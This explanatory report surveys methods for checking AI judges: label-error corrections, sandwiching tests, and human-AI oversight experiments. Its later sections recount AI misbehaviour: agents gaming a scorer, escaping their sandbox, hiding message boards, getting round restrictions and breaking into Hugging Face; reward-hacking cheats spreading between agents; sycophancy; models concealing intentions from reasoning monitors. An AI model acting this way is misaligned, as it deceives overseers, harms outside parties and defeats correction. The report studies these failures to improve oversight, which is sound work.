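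A team that knows the person's error rates can correct for them by applying the Rogan–Gladen formula to the person instead of the judge. For each group of outputs, the team subtracts 1% of the group's size from the number the person labelled bad, then divides by 0.90 − 0.01 = 0.89. This gives (189 − 100) / 0.89 = 100 bad outputs among all 10,000, and (86 − 5.85) / 0.89 = 90 among the 585 that the judge flagged. The judge's corrected sensitivity is 90 out of 100, which matches its true sensitivity.

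When bad outputs are rare, a small change in the person's assumed error rate can change the corrected result a lot. If the team assumed that the person wrongly called 0.5% of the good outputs bad, instead of 1%, it would calculate a sensitivity of about 60%. Choi and colleagues point out that labelling more outputs does not help, because the uncertainty is about the person's error rate. The team needs to measure that rate on a separate set of cases for which experts have settled the right answers.

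The correction also assumes that the person and the judge err independently. Suppose the person raises no false alarms but overlooks exactly the 10 bad outputs that the judge misses. The judge then appears to catch 90 out of 90, and the corrected figure is also 100%. Such overlap is likely if the person works from the judge's summary or lacks evidence that the judge also lacks.

Even careful human checkers can pass numbers that are wrong. In *PaperAnchor* (2026), a human checker recomputed numbers that AI agents had added to research drafts. Two separate audits had agreed that 13 of the numbers were wrong, but the checker passed 6 of them. Three of those six mistakes happened because the checker accepted written notes in a results file as evidence, which the instructions did not explicitly rule out. A second human checker did not accept the notes. If the first checker's labels had been the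 only ground truth, an AI judge's correct flags on those three numbers would have counted as false alarms.

### Choices that make an audit more reliable

The time to spend on each case depends on the audit's purpose. The AI reviewers in *Counting the Bandages* caught none of the defective drafts with no lookups, 32% with one, 48% with three and 100% with nine. Suppose one draft in ten is defective and the reviewer has 90 lookups. Checking 90 drafts with one lookup each would find about three defects, while checking 10 drafts with nine lookups each would find one. Brief checks on many cases are therefore better for learning that a judge is failing, though they will mostly find the easier faults. If a release depends on one verdict, that verdict needs a thorough check. These figures come from one AI model and 25 defective drafts per setting, so a team would have to measure its own auditors.

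AI reviewers can save time on a first pass, but a person still has to check for errors they miss. In *FinancialAuditBench*, agents typically completed tasks in seven to twelve minutes. When ten models reviewed and corrected finished workpapers, average scores rose for every model, but some errors remained and some workpapers got worse.

Seeded cases, which contain planted errors, measure how often auditors catch faults. If auditors find 12 of 20 seeded faults, their catch rate is probably between 36% and 81%. Even this rough estimate shows that a clean audit does not prove the judge made no mistakes. Sound cases in the same batch measure the auditors' false-alarm rate, and the correction for label errors requires both rates. Seeded cases with feedback may make auditors more likely to report a fault, as they did on DiagnosUs. Auditors should not be able to tell which cases are seeded until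 they have given their verdicts.

Several auditors are more useful than one if they work separately and the team combines their verdicts well. Suppose each auditor catches half of the faulty cases and wrongly flags 10% of the sound ones, and their errors are independent. A majority vote of three still catches only half of the faults. If the team instead looks more closely at every case that at least one auditor flags, it catches 87.5% of the faults but also has to examine 27% of the sound cases. The benefit is smaller when the auditors have read the same misleading summary, so each should record a verdict before seeing the judge's verdict or a colleague's.

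Auditors should also read some of the raw records, including a random sample not chosen by an AI. The novelist Robin Sloan argues in *Digital pantograph* that an AI model asked to read documents answers the questions it was given, whereas a person who reads them also thinks of new ones. The METR investigation partly supports this, since the early search for deception missed the faked commands, and the investigators wrote a search for them only after follow-up work had turned up examples. Random reading would not reliably have found them sooner, because they were rare and small in scale, but it would have helped the investigators judge how far to trust the AI analysts' descriptions. When a person has no time to verify a claim from scratch, the AI analyst should cite the exact place in the record so that the auditor can read it in context.

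## Sandwiching tests

Human auditors often can't know how many errors they missed. In a sandwiching test, non-experts oversee a model on a task, and experts then score the results to count the errors the non-experts missed. The test gets its name because the model's ability at the task falls between that of the non-experts and that of the experts.

### The design and its first trial

Ajeya Cotra proposed the design in 2021, and Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, tried it a year later. They illustrate it with Cotra's example of medical advice. A language model has absorbed more medical research than any clinician, along with plenty of outdated and false claims. Can people without medical training get it to give only sound advice? The test works as follows:

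1. The researchers choose a task for which experts can establish the right answers.
2. They measure how well the non-experts and the model each do alone, to confirm that both fall short of the experts.
3. The non-experts work with the model, using whatever method of oversight is under test. They get no help from the experts, including anything the experts have written.
4. The non-experts decide for themselves when the results are good enough.
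5. The experts score the results. The researchers then improve the method and try again.

The aim is to find a method that works on the first attempt, because in real use there may be no expert to reveal that it failed.

Bowman and colleagues simplified the design. Participants could talk to the model but not retrain it, and existing answer keys replaced the experts. One task used exam questions from MMLU. The other, QuALITY, used questions about short stories of around 5,000 words, and participants had only five minutes to read and answer. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

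| | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| Non-experts alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| Non-experts with the model | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| Non-experts with the model, weighted vote | 78.0 | 86.0 |
| Experts (earlier estimates) | 90.0 | 93.5 |

People and model together did clearly better than either alone. But each result comes from only four people, because the researchers dropped one participant from each group of five for doing too well unaided. Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, so they could learn how far to trust the model, which people relying on a judge usually cannot do. Their combined vote was also overconfident. It reached the highest possible confidence, 99%, on 84 of the 100 MMLU questions, but only 81% of those answers were right.

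The MMLU result may also involve very little oversight. A person who knows 43 of 100 answers and guesses the rest from four options would score about 57. If that person instead accepted the model's answers to the other 57 questions, and the model was right on 57% of them (its score with a plain prompt), the total would rise to about 76. This is almost exactly the observed result, and reaching it doesn't require the person to catch any of the model's mistakes.

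Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the data and found some support for this explanation. On MMLU, participants who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to answer correctly, though this may be because harder questions led to longer conversations. The explanation does not work for QuALITY, where few people could have known the answers in advance. Where it applies, the benefit will shrink as models come to know everything their overseers know.

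Later results have been mixed. Recchia and colleagues cite Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 review of 106 experiments, in which people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two did alone. They also cite experiments by Khan and colleagues in which an AI adviser argued for the wrong answer half the time. The judges, who were people or models, agreed more often with stronger advisers and became less accurate as a result.

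### Checking an AI that is usually right

Recchia and colleagues ran two experiments of their own that more closely resemble relying on an AI judge. Participants knew that the AI was usually but not always right. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban (an artificial language), so participants rarely knew the answers. Each question had two options, and the AI's initial answer was right 75% of the time.

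In the first experiment, 192 people answered four questions each with help from GPT-3.5, spending about seven minutes on each. They could question the model freely but not search the web. Their accuracy rose from 55% before the conversation to 71% after it, significantly below 75%. They would have done better by accepting the AI's initial answer every time.

Participants showed some ability to tell good answers from bad ones. When the AI's initial answer was right, their confidence in it rose on average by the equivalent of moving from 50% to 82%. When it was wrong, their confidence still rose, but by the equivalent of moving from 50% to 69%.

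Half of the participants first read arguments that the AI had written for both options. This did not significantly improve overall accuracy, which was 73% with the arguments and 69% without them. But these participants were more accurate on the questions where the AI's initial answer was wrong. The researchers had not planned this comparison, and it involves only one question per person, so it needs replication. It is still the most useful result here on silent failures. Telling some participants about a possible £6 bonus for good questioning made no clear difference.

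The researchers also read the 72 conversations in which a participant reached the right answer even though the AI's first answer was wrong. In 20 of them, the AI simply switched to supporting the right answer. In 40, the participant drew out contradictions, combined information from several questions, or both. Those 40 cases involved real oversight, but Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would not work against an AI that is consistently mistaken or good at deception.

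In the second experiment, people had much more time and better tools. The 106 participants were freelancers who each answered 48 questions over several weeks for at least $840. For each question, they gave an initial view, read an answer and explanation from GPT-4, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. Half also received a list of research questions written by GPT-4 to help them check its answer.

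The list did not help. Participants who had it were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for those without it. Among the first 67 participants, those with the list did slightly but significantly worse. The difference disappeared in a later group, whose members earned an extra $15 for each correct answer. Experts had judged only about 40% of the suggested questions likely to be useful, so a better list might have worked.

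More worryingly, participants became more confident in the AI's answer after researching it online, even when the answer was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. A wrong answer usually contains many true statements, and a person who confirms several of them may trust the conclusion too.

Ten other people did the same research without seeing any AI answer, and were right 73% of the time. So 20 minutes of research with GPT-4's answer was about as good as 20 minutes without it, and no better than accepting the answer without checking it. Scores among the ten people without an AI answer ranged from 50% to 90%, and the top two scored higher than all 106 people in the main experiment.

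Participants in both experiments recorded a view before seeing the AI's answer, but this did not prevent this drift. Recording a view first is still sensible for auditors, since most participants were close to guessing at that point and had little reason to stick to their view. Hiding the AI's answer is not always enough either, because an overseer may guess it. For example, someone checking whether a generally excellent model is safe may expect it to be safe before seeing any evidence.

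### Evidence helps more than verdicts

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers et al., 2025) tested more forms of help. The assistant was an AI judge that Google DeepMind built to decide whether sentences written by its Gemini models were accurate. The judge searched the web, selected quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. On 1,918 sentences, it was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individual human raters.

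The researchers ran the judge 50 times on each sentence and used the share of runs that agreed as a measure of confidence. On the 280 sentences where that share was 62% or lower, the judge was right 60.5% of the time, and a majority vote of human raters was right 71.3% of the time. They then gave separate groups of raters different parts of the judge's output. The table shows how accurate individual raters were on these 280 sentences.

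| What the raters saw | When the judge was right | When the judge was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the judge | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% (no clear change) |
| All of that, plus reasoning and verdicts | 86% | Significantly worse |
| All of that, plus the judge's confidence | 84% | Significantly worse |
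| Opposing cases for "accurate" and "inaccurate" | No clear change | No clear change |

Raters who saw everything did best when the judge was right, but worse than unaided raters when it was wrong. Showing raters only the evidence helped when the judge was right and did no noticeable harm when it was wrong. Even misguided searches may turn up useful sources, and raters who see no verdict have to interpret those sources themselves.

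Jain and colleagues then kept the judge's verdict where its confidence was high and otherwise used the majority vote of human raters who had the evidence. Overall accuracy was 91.3%, better than the judge alone. This figure is probably a little optimistic, because they chose the confidence threshold using the same sentences. The method also depends on the judge being less confident when it is wrong, because the raters don't review verdicts it is confident about.

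The benefit didn't last. As individual raters gained practice, their unaided accuracy on the full set rose from 75.1% to 82.7%. By then the evidence no longer made them significantly more accurate on the difficult sentences, and seeing the judge's full output, including its verdicts and confidence, made them less accurate. A team that finds a good way to present a judge's work should therefore test it again once its reviewers have gained experience.

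### Overseeing a software specification

Most of these experiments used questions with a fixed answer. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi and colleagues, 2026) applied the design to requirements documents, which describe what a new website should do. A user knows roughly what they want but can't write a professional specification or check a finished program. The system divides the job into a tree of small decisions, and for each one the user can choose or rank options, or answer "don't know" or "don't care". The system uses each answer to revise the remaining questions, and a model then writes the document.

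The researchers started from 37 detailed documents based on real websites and measured what share of each document's requirements the new version satisfied. They compared their system with an ordinary conversation about the same website.

| Model | Ordinary conversation | Small decisions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.503 | 0.670 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.565 | 0.618 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.359 | 0.554 |

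The paper's headline 54% improvement is the relative gain for Gemini, and it looks too high. Gemini scored 0.464 with no conversation, and against that baseline the gain is 19%. The averages are also hard to reconcile with the scores for the documents' five sections. GPT-5's reported overall gain is 0.167, but its largest gain in any section is 0.128. A simple average of the section scores gives gains of about 31% for Gemini and 18% for GPT-5, which are still substantial.

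The bigger problem is that almost no people took part. DeepSeek-R1 played the non-expert, with access to the full target document, and another model, Qwen3-235B, replaced the expert scorer. Zhou and colleagues checked the simulated user against real interactions, but a simulated user with access to every requirement may recognise a good option more easily than a person with a vague idea. Only one real user tried the system, on 10 cases. That user's documents improved as the questions continued, but this test included no comparison with an ordinary conversation.

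The paper describes the results as expert-level, but even the best average left a third of the requirements unmet, and no expert used the system for comparison. The experiment is good evidence that small, specific questions can draw out what a user wants. It is much weaker evidence about whether people would notice a mistake, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the system could build on an early misunderstanding. A test of an AI judge can't use another AI as the expert scorer without first checking the scorer against people, because the judge and scorer may make the same errors.

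### Turning the design into a test of an AI judge

To test an AI judge, researchers need outputs for which experts have already decided the correct verdicts. They split non-experts into three groups to judge these outputs. One group works alone, one works with the judge, and one works with a version that the researchers have altered to make more mistakes. Nobody in the last two groups knows which version they have. The researchers then calculate the groups' accuracy separately for the cases the judge got right and those it got wrong.

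Suppose non-experts working alone are right on 65 of 100 pass-or-fail cases, the usual judge on 90, and the weakened judge on 60. People accept 95% of either judge's correct verdicts and reject 20% of its wrong ones.

| Group | Accuracy when the judge is right | Accuracy when the judge is wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| With the usual judge | 95% | 20% | 87.5% |
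| With the weakened judge | 95% | 20% | 65% |

The usual judge raised overall accuracy from 65% to 87.5%, but a team that looked only at that gain would miss that people working with the judge catch only 20% of its errors. If it deteriorated as much as the weakened version, they would keep accepting its verdicts without noticing that it no longer improved their accuracy.

It also matters whether people improve on the judge at all. In this example, accepting every verdict from the usual judge would give 90% accuracy, so the people make the result slightly worse. Let a be the judge's accuracy, c the share of its wrong verdicts that people reject, and w the share of its correct verdicts that they reject. People improve on the judge only if

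(1 − a) × c > a × w

If a judge is right 90% of the time, having people review every verdict improves accuracy only when c, the share of wrong verdicts they correct, is more than nine times w, the share of correct verdicts they reject. If the judge is right 99% of the time, c has to be more than 99 times w. Reviewing every verdict of a very good judge can therefore do more harm than good, unless reviewers almost never reject a correct one. This is why Jain and colleagues did well by sending people only the cases where their judge was unsure.

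The weakened judge should make realistic mistakes. To imitate a mistaken judge, it is best to reuse wrong verdicts found in spot checks, since errors invented for the test may be easier to notice. A compromised judge might argue well for a false verdict, so another group of participants should work with a model instructed to do that. Participants should not learn the right answers during the test. At the end, the researchers can ask each participant whether they would keep using the judge, because someone may miss many errors and still sense that something is wrong.

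A useful test needs many wrong verdicts. Distinguishing a group that catches 60% of them from one that catches 40% takes roughly 95 decisions on wrong verdicts in each group, and more if the same people or cases appear repeatedly. If the judge is right 95% of the time, it takes about 1,900 ordinary cases to get that many wrong verdicts, so the researchers will probably have to add some. But people tend to miss fewer errors when errors are common, so at least one group should see wrong verdicts at their normal rate, even if its results are less precise.

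### What a pass proves

Suppose people in a sandwiching test reject 90% of a judge's wrong verdicts and very few of its correct ones. This is good evidence that similar people would notice similar failures in real use if they had as much time and reason to check. But the test covers only failures that the experts can see, so it misses mistakes they share with the judge. The evidence is also weaker for long records, where even skilled auditors with AI help have struggled to detect sabotage.

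A pass also proves little if the judge behaves well only when tested. Using verdicts the judge has already given in real use reduces this risk, unless participants need to question the judge, because it would then be answering during the test.

The hardest problem is whether the result transfers to work that no expert can score. Bowkis and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute point out that researchers can currently test their methods reliably only on models weaker than people, and that these methods may stop working on more capable models. Experiments so far give some reason to expect this. Combining a person's knowledge with the model's stops helping once the model already knows everything the person knows, and a more capable judge may contradict itself less often.

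One of the two stand-ins that Bowkis and colleagues propose for work beyond expert level is a task that only non-experts find hard to supervise, as in ordinary sandwiching. To resemble safety research, the task should require judgement, such as deciding what an experiment implies, and not just specialist facts. Someone who lacks a fact can look it up, but may have no similar way to make up for poor judgement.

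The other stand-in is finished research that is newer than the model's training data. Researchers could give non-experts and an AI judge the notes and early results from a completed project, ask which conclusion they support, and compare the verdict with what the project eventually found. The judge cannot have memorised the result, but it must also be prevented from searching for it. Few projects are suitable because each new model has more recent training data. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using older models in some experiments, which would make more projects available but test a weaker judge. Because people were able to establish these projects' results, this stand-in, like the first, does not include errors that no human would ever recognise.

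*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a different approach that needs no answer key. After a model answers a question, other models look for a specific error in the answer, such as a false step in a proof. A person decides only whether that error is real, which may be possible without understanding the whole proof. An answer counts as correct if nobody proves it wrong.

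They tried this with eight models, which wrote 352 mathematics questions and answered each other's. They also replaced the human adjudicators with weaker models to imitate people judging work beyond their ability. Even with GPT-3.5 deciding the disputes, the ranking of the eight models hardly changed. This is encouraging for oversight by people who are less capable than the models they oversee, but a stable ranking does not mean every decision was right.

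An answer can survive criticism and still be wrong. Marro and colleagues used another model to compare pairs of surviving answers to the same question, and 160 of 3,779 pairs contradicted each other, so at least one answer in each of those pairs was wrong. The rate was close to zero for pairs from the strongest models, but this comparison cannot detect an error that both answers share. Relying on criticism also requires mistakes that someone can point to, as in mathematics and code. An overconfident safety assessment might misjudge how much the evidence proves without containing any specific false step.

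## Signals from deployment and downstream behaviour

A judge's errors can also show up later, in the behaviour of a model that people trained or released based on the judge's verdicts. People can notice bad behaviour without having correct verdicts to compare against, and that behaviour can reveal errors nobody thought to test for. But the model has to misbehave first, so the warning may come with the harm or after it.

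### From a wrong verdict to bad behaviour

One wrong training reward among thousands makes little difference, but a judge that keeps making the same mistake can teach the model a bad habit. A wrong verdict in a release decision can let an already faulty model reach users. In both cases, a user, a monitor or an outsider has to notice the behaviour, and someone then has to trace it to the judge.

Tracing a behaviour can take months even when it is easy to see. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models began to mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. After the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, so OpenAI looked for verbal tics. It included "goblin" in the search only because a safety researcher had come across a few mentions. Use of the word in ChatGPT had risen by 175%, but the increase did not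 seem alarming at the time.

The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, a few months later. OpenAI then found that an optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, about 78 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT. In 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI audited, a reward signal used to train that personality tended to score answers with creature words higher. The habit had also spread to answers without the personality. GPT-5.5 started training before anyone found the cause, and it had the habit too.

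Mentions of goblins are harmless and easy to count. If the same reward had favoured answers that sounded slightly too certain, OpenAI would have had no odd word to search for.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A more serious case involved GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how an update made the model more sycophantic, so it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

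The update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI then ran its usual checks on the new version. One was an A/B test, which gives a small group of users the new version and compares their reactions with those of other users.

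| Check | What it measured | Result | What it left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepared tests | Maths, coding, chat quality and personality | Generally good | Sycophancy, which no release test tracked |
| Safety tests | Mostly direct harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide | Did not stop the release | Flattery of ordinary users |
| A/B test | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down, preferences and usage | Users seemed to like the update | Whether the answers were good for them |
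| Conversations with expert testers | How the model felt in use | Some unease | How common or serious the problem was |

The A/B test added little independent evidence because its results partly depended on thumbs-ups, which the new reward had already trained the model to earn.

Accounts differ on how clearly the testers warned OpenAI. The company writes that some testers felt the model was "slightly" off but did not explicitly flag sycophancy. The Decoder reports that the team responsible for tone found this version too sycophantic and warned against releasing it. Managers released it anyway, partly because users in the A/B test had returned more often. If The Decoder's account is right, one check caught the failure and managers overruled it.

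OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. By Sunday, the company could see the problem clearly from user feedback and internal signals. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the case, says the company had put too much weight on short-term feedback.

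This was at most partly a failure of an AI judge, because users gave the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, several changes contributed, and OpenAI released the update despite its testers' unease. But an AI judge that had learned to predict users' approval could easily make the same error, and an A/B test that measured approval would not expose it.

Within a few days, users exposed sycophancy that the prepared tests had missed, probably because the change was so blatant. The Decoder reports that the March version OpenAI restored also had sycophancy problems. This milder sycophancy had apparently been present for weeks without a comparable backlash.

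### Agents trying to satisfy a scorer

In the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, AI agents went to extreme lengths to satisfy an automated scorer. They were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI ran the test without the safeguards it uses for customers, in an environment it had tried to isolate. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their unauthorised message board.

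According to METR, the agents worked out within hours how to produce the expected answers without doing the tasks. But they believed the scorer would also read their transcripts and reject answers obtained in the wrong way. They therefore looked for ways to fool it, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. About 1,200 agents used the message board, and about 700 joined the attack.

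The scorer made no such check. It would have accepted the answers that the agents already had, so the attack could not improve their scores. If they had submitted those answers, OpenAI might have seen only an unusually good result. Because the agents wrongly believed the scorer was strict, they did far more damage than the cheating alone would have done.

Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's technical report reconstructing the incident. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company detected the attack.

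| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who noticed and what they did |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-May | Agents in training began leaving messages for one another | OpenAI did not yet recognise the pattern |
| Late May | Agents gained internet access that OpenAI had not allowed | An internal OpenAI team saw some of this activity and an agent using the message board |
| 27 June | Agents explored OpenAI's research network | A security tool raised an alert, but on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
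| 4–7 July | Agents' activity made an internal service fail | Security staff found and blocked a serious intrusion, and the tests resumed |
| 8 July | Agents got round the new restrictions and set up another message board | OpenAI did not detect this at the time |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected the intrusion with its own AI-assisted monitoring and disclosed it on 16 July |
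| 17 July | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face | It asked, as a customer, whether the intrusion had affected its data |
| 19 July | Agents gained control of part of OpenAI's research systems | A security tool raised an alert, and OpenAI began stopping the tests |
| 20–21 July | OpenAI linked its agents to the attack | It told Hugging Face and then the public |

The victim discovered the attack before OpenAI, whose agents were carrying it out. OpenAI had seen warning signs more than six weeks earlier, but the leaders who handled the intrusion in early July did not understand what the agents' messages meant. People had looked at the trace the agents left, but nobody with the authority to stop the tests recognised how serious it was.

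There were also signs in training. In one case, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It gained access to the original, copied it and received a positive reward. Such rewards reinforced this sort of behaviour. OpenAI found only after the incident, when it reviewed old training records, that the behaviour had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model in the attack.

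The link between those rewards and the attack is plausible but unproven. The agents also had impossible tasks and a lot of time, and they encouraged one another. The missing safeguards mattered too. In later tests, the models' tendency to break into other systems could fall by a factor of more than 100 when OpenAI used the instructions and software it provides to customers.

OpenAI already had AI monitors that read models' reasoning, but it did not run them on these tests. It says its current monitoring system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is credible, since the agents wrote openly about deceiving the scorer, but OpenAI had improved the system knowing about the incident. The staff would also have had to respond more firmly than they did on 27 June.

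### How one accepted cheat can spread

A single wrong verdict can do much more damage when agents learn from one another's accepted work. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a group of agents trying to prove mathematical theorems, one of which found that the grader would accept proofs that proved nothing. The system automatically shared every accepted proof, so agents looking for good techniques found the fraudulent proofs. The group soon had accepted proofs for all 34 remaining problems.

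*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments that tested this effect. Each agent worked on a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would always fail. The instructions forbade code that simply returned the test's expected answer, and required agents to report any task they could not complete properly. In most experiments, agents could also read their teammates' earlier submissions, labelled by whether an automatic check had accepted them.

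The table shows results from several experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

| What the agent could see | Share of agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only its own task | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |

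The AI reviewer in the last row approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat copied the approach. When an automatic check had rejected the cheat, most agents copied it. Catching a cheat is therefore not enough to stop it from spreading if other agents can still read it.

The label and the code both seem to encourage copying, because agents learn from the label that the system tolerates the cheat and from the code how to do it. A sentence saying that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests had a similar effect to a label. Among agents that had seen no cheat, this sentence was associated with an increase in cheating from 4 in 68 to 30 in 68.

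Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were also more likely to cheat on a new problem in the same conversation (70%, compared with 32% of agents that had not seen one). The difference nearly disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes. A team that finds a wrongly accepted cheat should therefore correct the verdict and restart the agents that saw it.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours. None of the submissions had labels. On one problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds after a planted agent cheated. On another problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so the spread depends heavily on the task.

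The effect of an accepted cheat also depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. One accepted cheat raised the share of GPT-5.6 Terra agents that cheated from 17% to 58%. About 80% of the agents in the study ran GPT-5.6 Luna, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, so the 94% figure may not apply to other models or tasks. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so they are better evidence of how cheating spreads than of how often it starts.

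Spot checks are more likely to reveal an AI judge's mistake once a cheat it accepted has spread to other agents. Suppose 50 agents see one wrongly accepted cheat and 94% of them cheat in the same way. The judge will probably pass those 47 cheats too, since it passed the first. One cheat among many honest submissions is hard to find in a spot check, but a person who reads one of these 50 agents' submissions at random has a 94% chance of finding a cheat.

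Warnings work better before the system has accepted a cheat. When an honest agent warned its team about the faulty test, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82% copied one the system had already accepted. Vaid recommends accepting work only after it has passed hidden tests, which agents cannot see and so cannot easily tailor their code to.

### Failures that users like or cannot see

Users can expose a failure quickly if they notice it and dislike it. Suppose a service gives 10 million answers a day and 1% of them are bad. If users notice half of the bad answers and report one in 1,000 of those they notice, the service receives 50 complaints a day. If they notice only one bad answer in 1,000, it receives one complaint every ten days at the same reporting rate.

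User feedback is more misleading when users like the failure, because complaints may fall and approval may rise as the model gets worse. This is why the sycophantic GPT-4o did well in its A/B test. A judge that rewards confident medical advice could cause the same problem if patients prefer confident answers and rarely learn which ones were wrong.

Other failures leave nothing for users to notice. OpenAI found that GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for information. This "calculator hacking" made up most of the model's deceptive behaviour after release, but a user who received a correct sum would have had little reason to complain. According to an OpenAI passage that Jayjader quotes in a forum comment, the cause was a training bug that rewarded superficial use of web tools.

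Developers can look for such failures by replaying real conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI does this:

1. Take a random sample of conversations with the current model, with identifying details removed.
2. Cut each one off after a user's message and have the new model write the next answer.
3. Search these answers for new kinds of misbehaviour, and have AI judges count the known kinds.
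4. After release, repeat the count on real answers and compare it with the forecast.

The method would reportedly have revealed calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1. Among misbehaviours whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, it correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. But across all 20 kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4, its forecasts were not reliably better than assuming no change.

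The largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 was on calculator hacking. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, and the rate after release was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The main cause seems to have been that the replay used for the forecast did not accurately reproduce the model's real working conditions, such as its tools.

The comparison in step 4 can reveal a bad forecast but not a bad judge, because the same AI judges count misbehaviour before and after release. If they miss half of it both times, the forecast can still match the measured outcome perfectly, so the real answers still need spot checks.

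### Signals to watch

The most useful warning is a rise in a judge's scores while independent outcomes stay flat. Suppose a company uses an AI judge to train a customer-service assistant, and the share of answers that pass rises from 80% to 92%. In past records, customers came back with the same problem after half of the bad answers and 5% of the good ones. If the improvement is real, the share of customers who come back should fall from 14% to 8.6%. With 1,000 conversations before the change and 1,000 after it, a fall of that size would almost certainly be visible. If the share stays at 14%, the judge has probably started to pass more bad answers.

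An outcome used as a check has to be independent of the reward. For example, repeat contacts would be a poor check if the company had also trained the assistant to discourage customers from coming back.

Several other signals deserve investigation, although each can have an innocent cause.

| Signal | Possible innocent cause | What to check first |
|---|---|---|
| A model passes tasks that should be impossible | The tasks were solvable after all | Read the work that passed |
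| Many agents suddenly succeed in the same way | One of them found a legitimate method | Run hidden tests on their work |
| Testers are uneasy although the scores are good | The style is unfamiliar | Collect examples and test for the problem before release |
| An odd word or format becomes more common | Users are asking for it | Compare the judge's scores for answers with and without it |
| Models reason more about how someone will grade them | More of the tasks mention grading | Look for the same reasoning in ordinary tasks |

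Teams can look for the first of these signals by mixing a few impossible tasks into training and testing, as long as they give the model an acceptable way to report that a task is impossible. Any pass on such a task needs an explanation, and teams can find these passes without reading thousands of ordinary successes.

OpenAI has seen the last signal in practice. Its o3 model and later ones reasoned more about rewards, grading and oversight as some training runs progressed. Developers should be careful about penalising such reasoning. Vaid cites work by Baker and colleagues in which the researchers made a monitor of the models' reasoning part of the reward. Under strong training pressure, the models kept cheating but stopped revealing their intentions.

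When a complaint or an incident reveals a bad output, the team should look up the judge's verdict on it. If people confirm 40 bad outputs in a month and the judge had passed 30 of them, it caught only 25% of the confirmed failures. That figure does not apply to failures that nobody reports, but it is easy to calculate.

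## Combining checks that may share blind spots

A team can use spot checks, planted errors, human audits and deployment monitoring on the same judge so that each might catch what the others miss. This works only to the extent that the checks miss different failures.

### The arithmetic of combined checks

Suppose each of four checks catches half of all failures, and their misses are independent. All four will miss a given failure with probability 0.5^4, or about 6%, so together they catch about 94%.

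Now suppose that 30% of failures are invisible to all four checks, perhaps because the checks rely on the same incomplete records. Each check still catches half of all failures, so out of every 100 it catches 50 of the 70 visible ones, or 71%. All four miss a visible failure with probability 0.286^4, or 0.7%. Together the checks catch 99.3% of visible failures, or about 70% of all failures.

| Number of checks | Caught if the checks are independent | Caught if 30% of failures are invisible to all |
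|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 75% | 64% |
| 4 | 94% | 70% |
| 8 | 99.6% | 70% |

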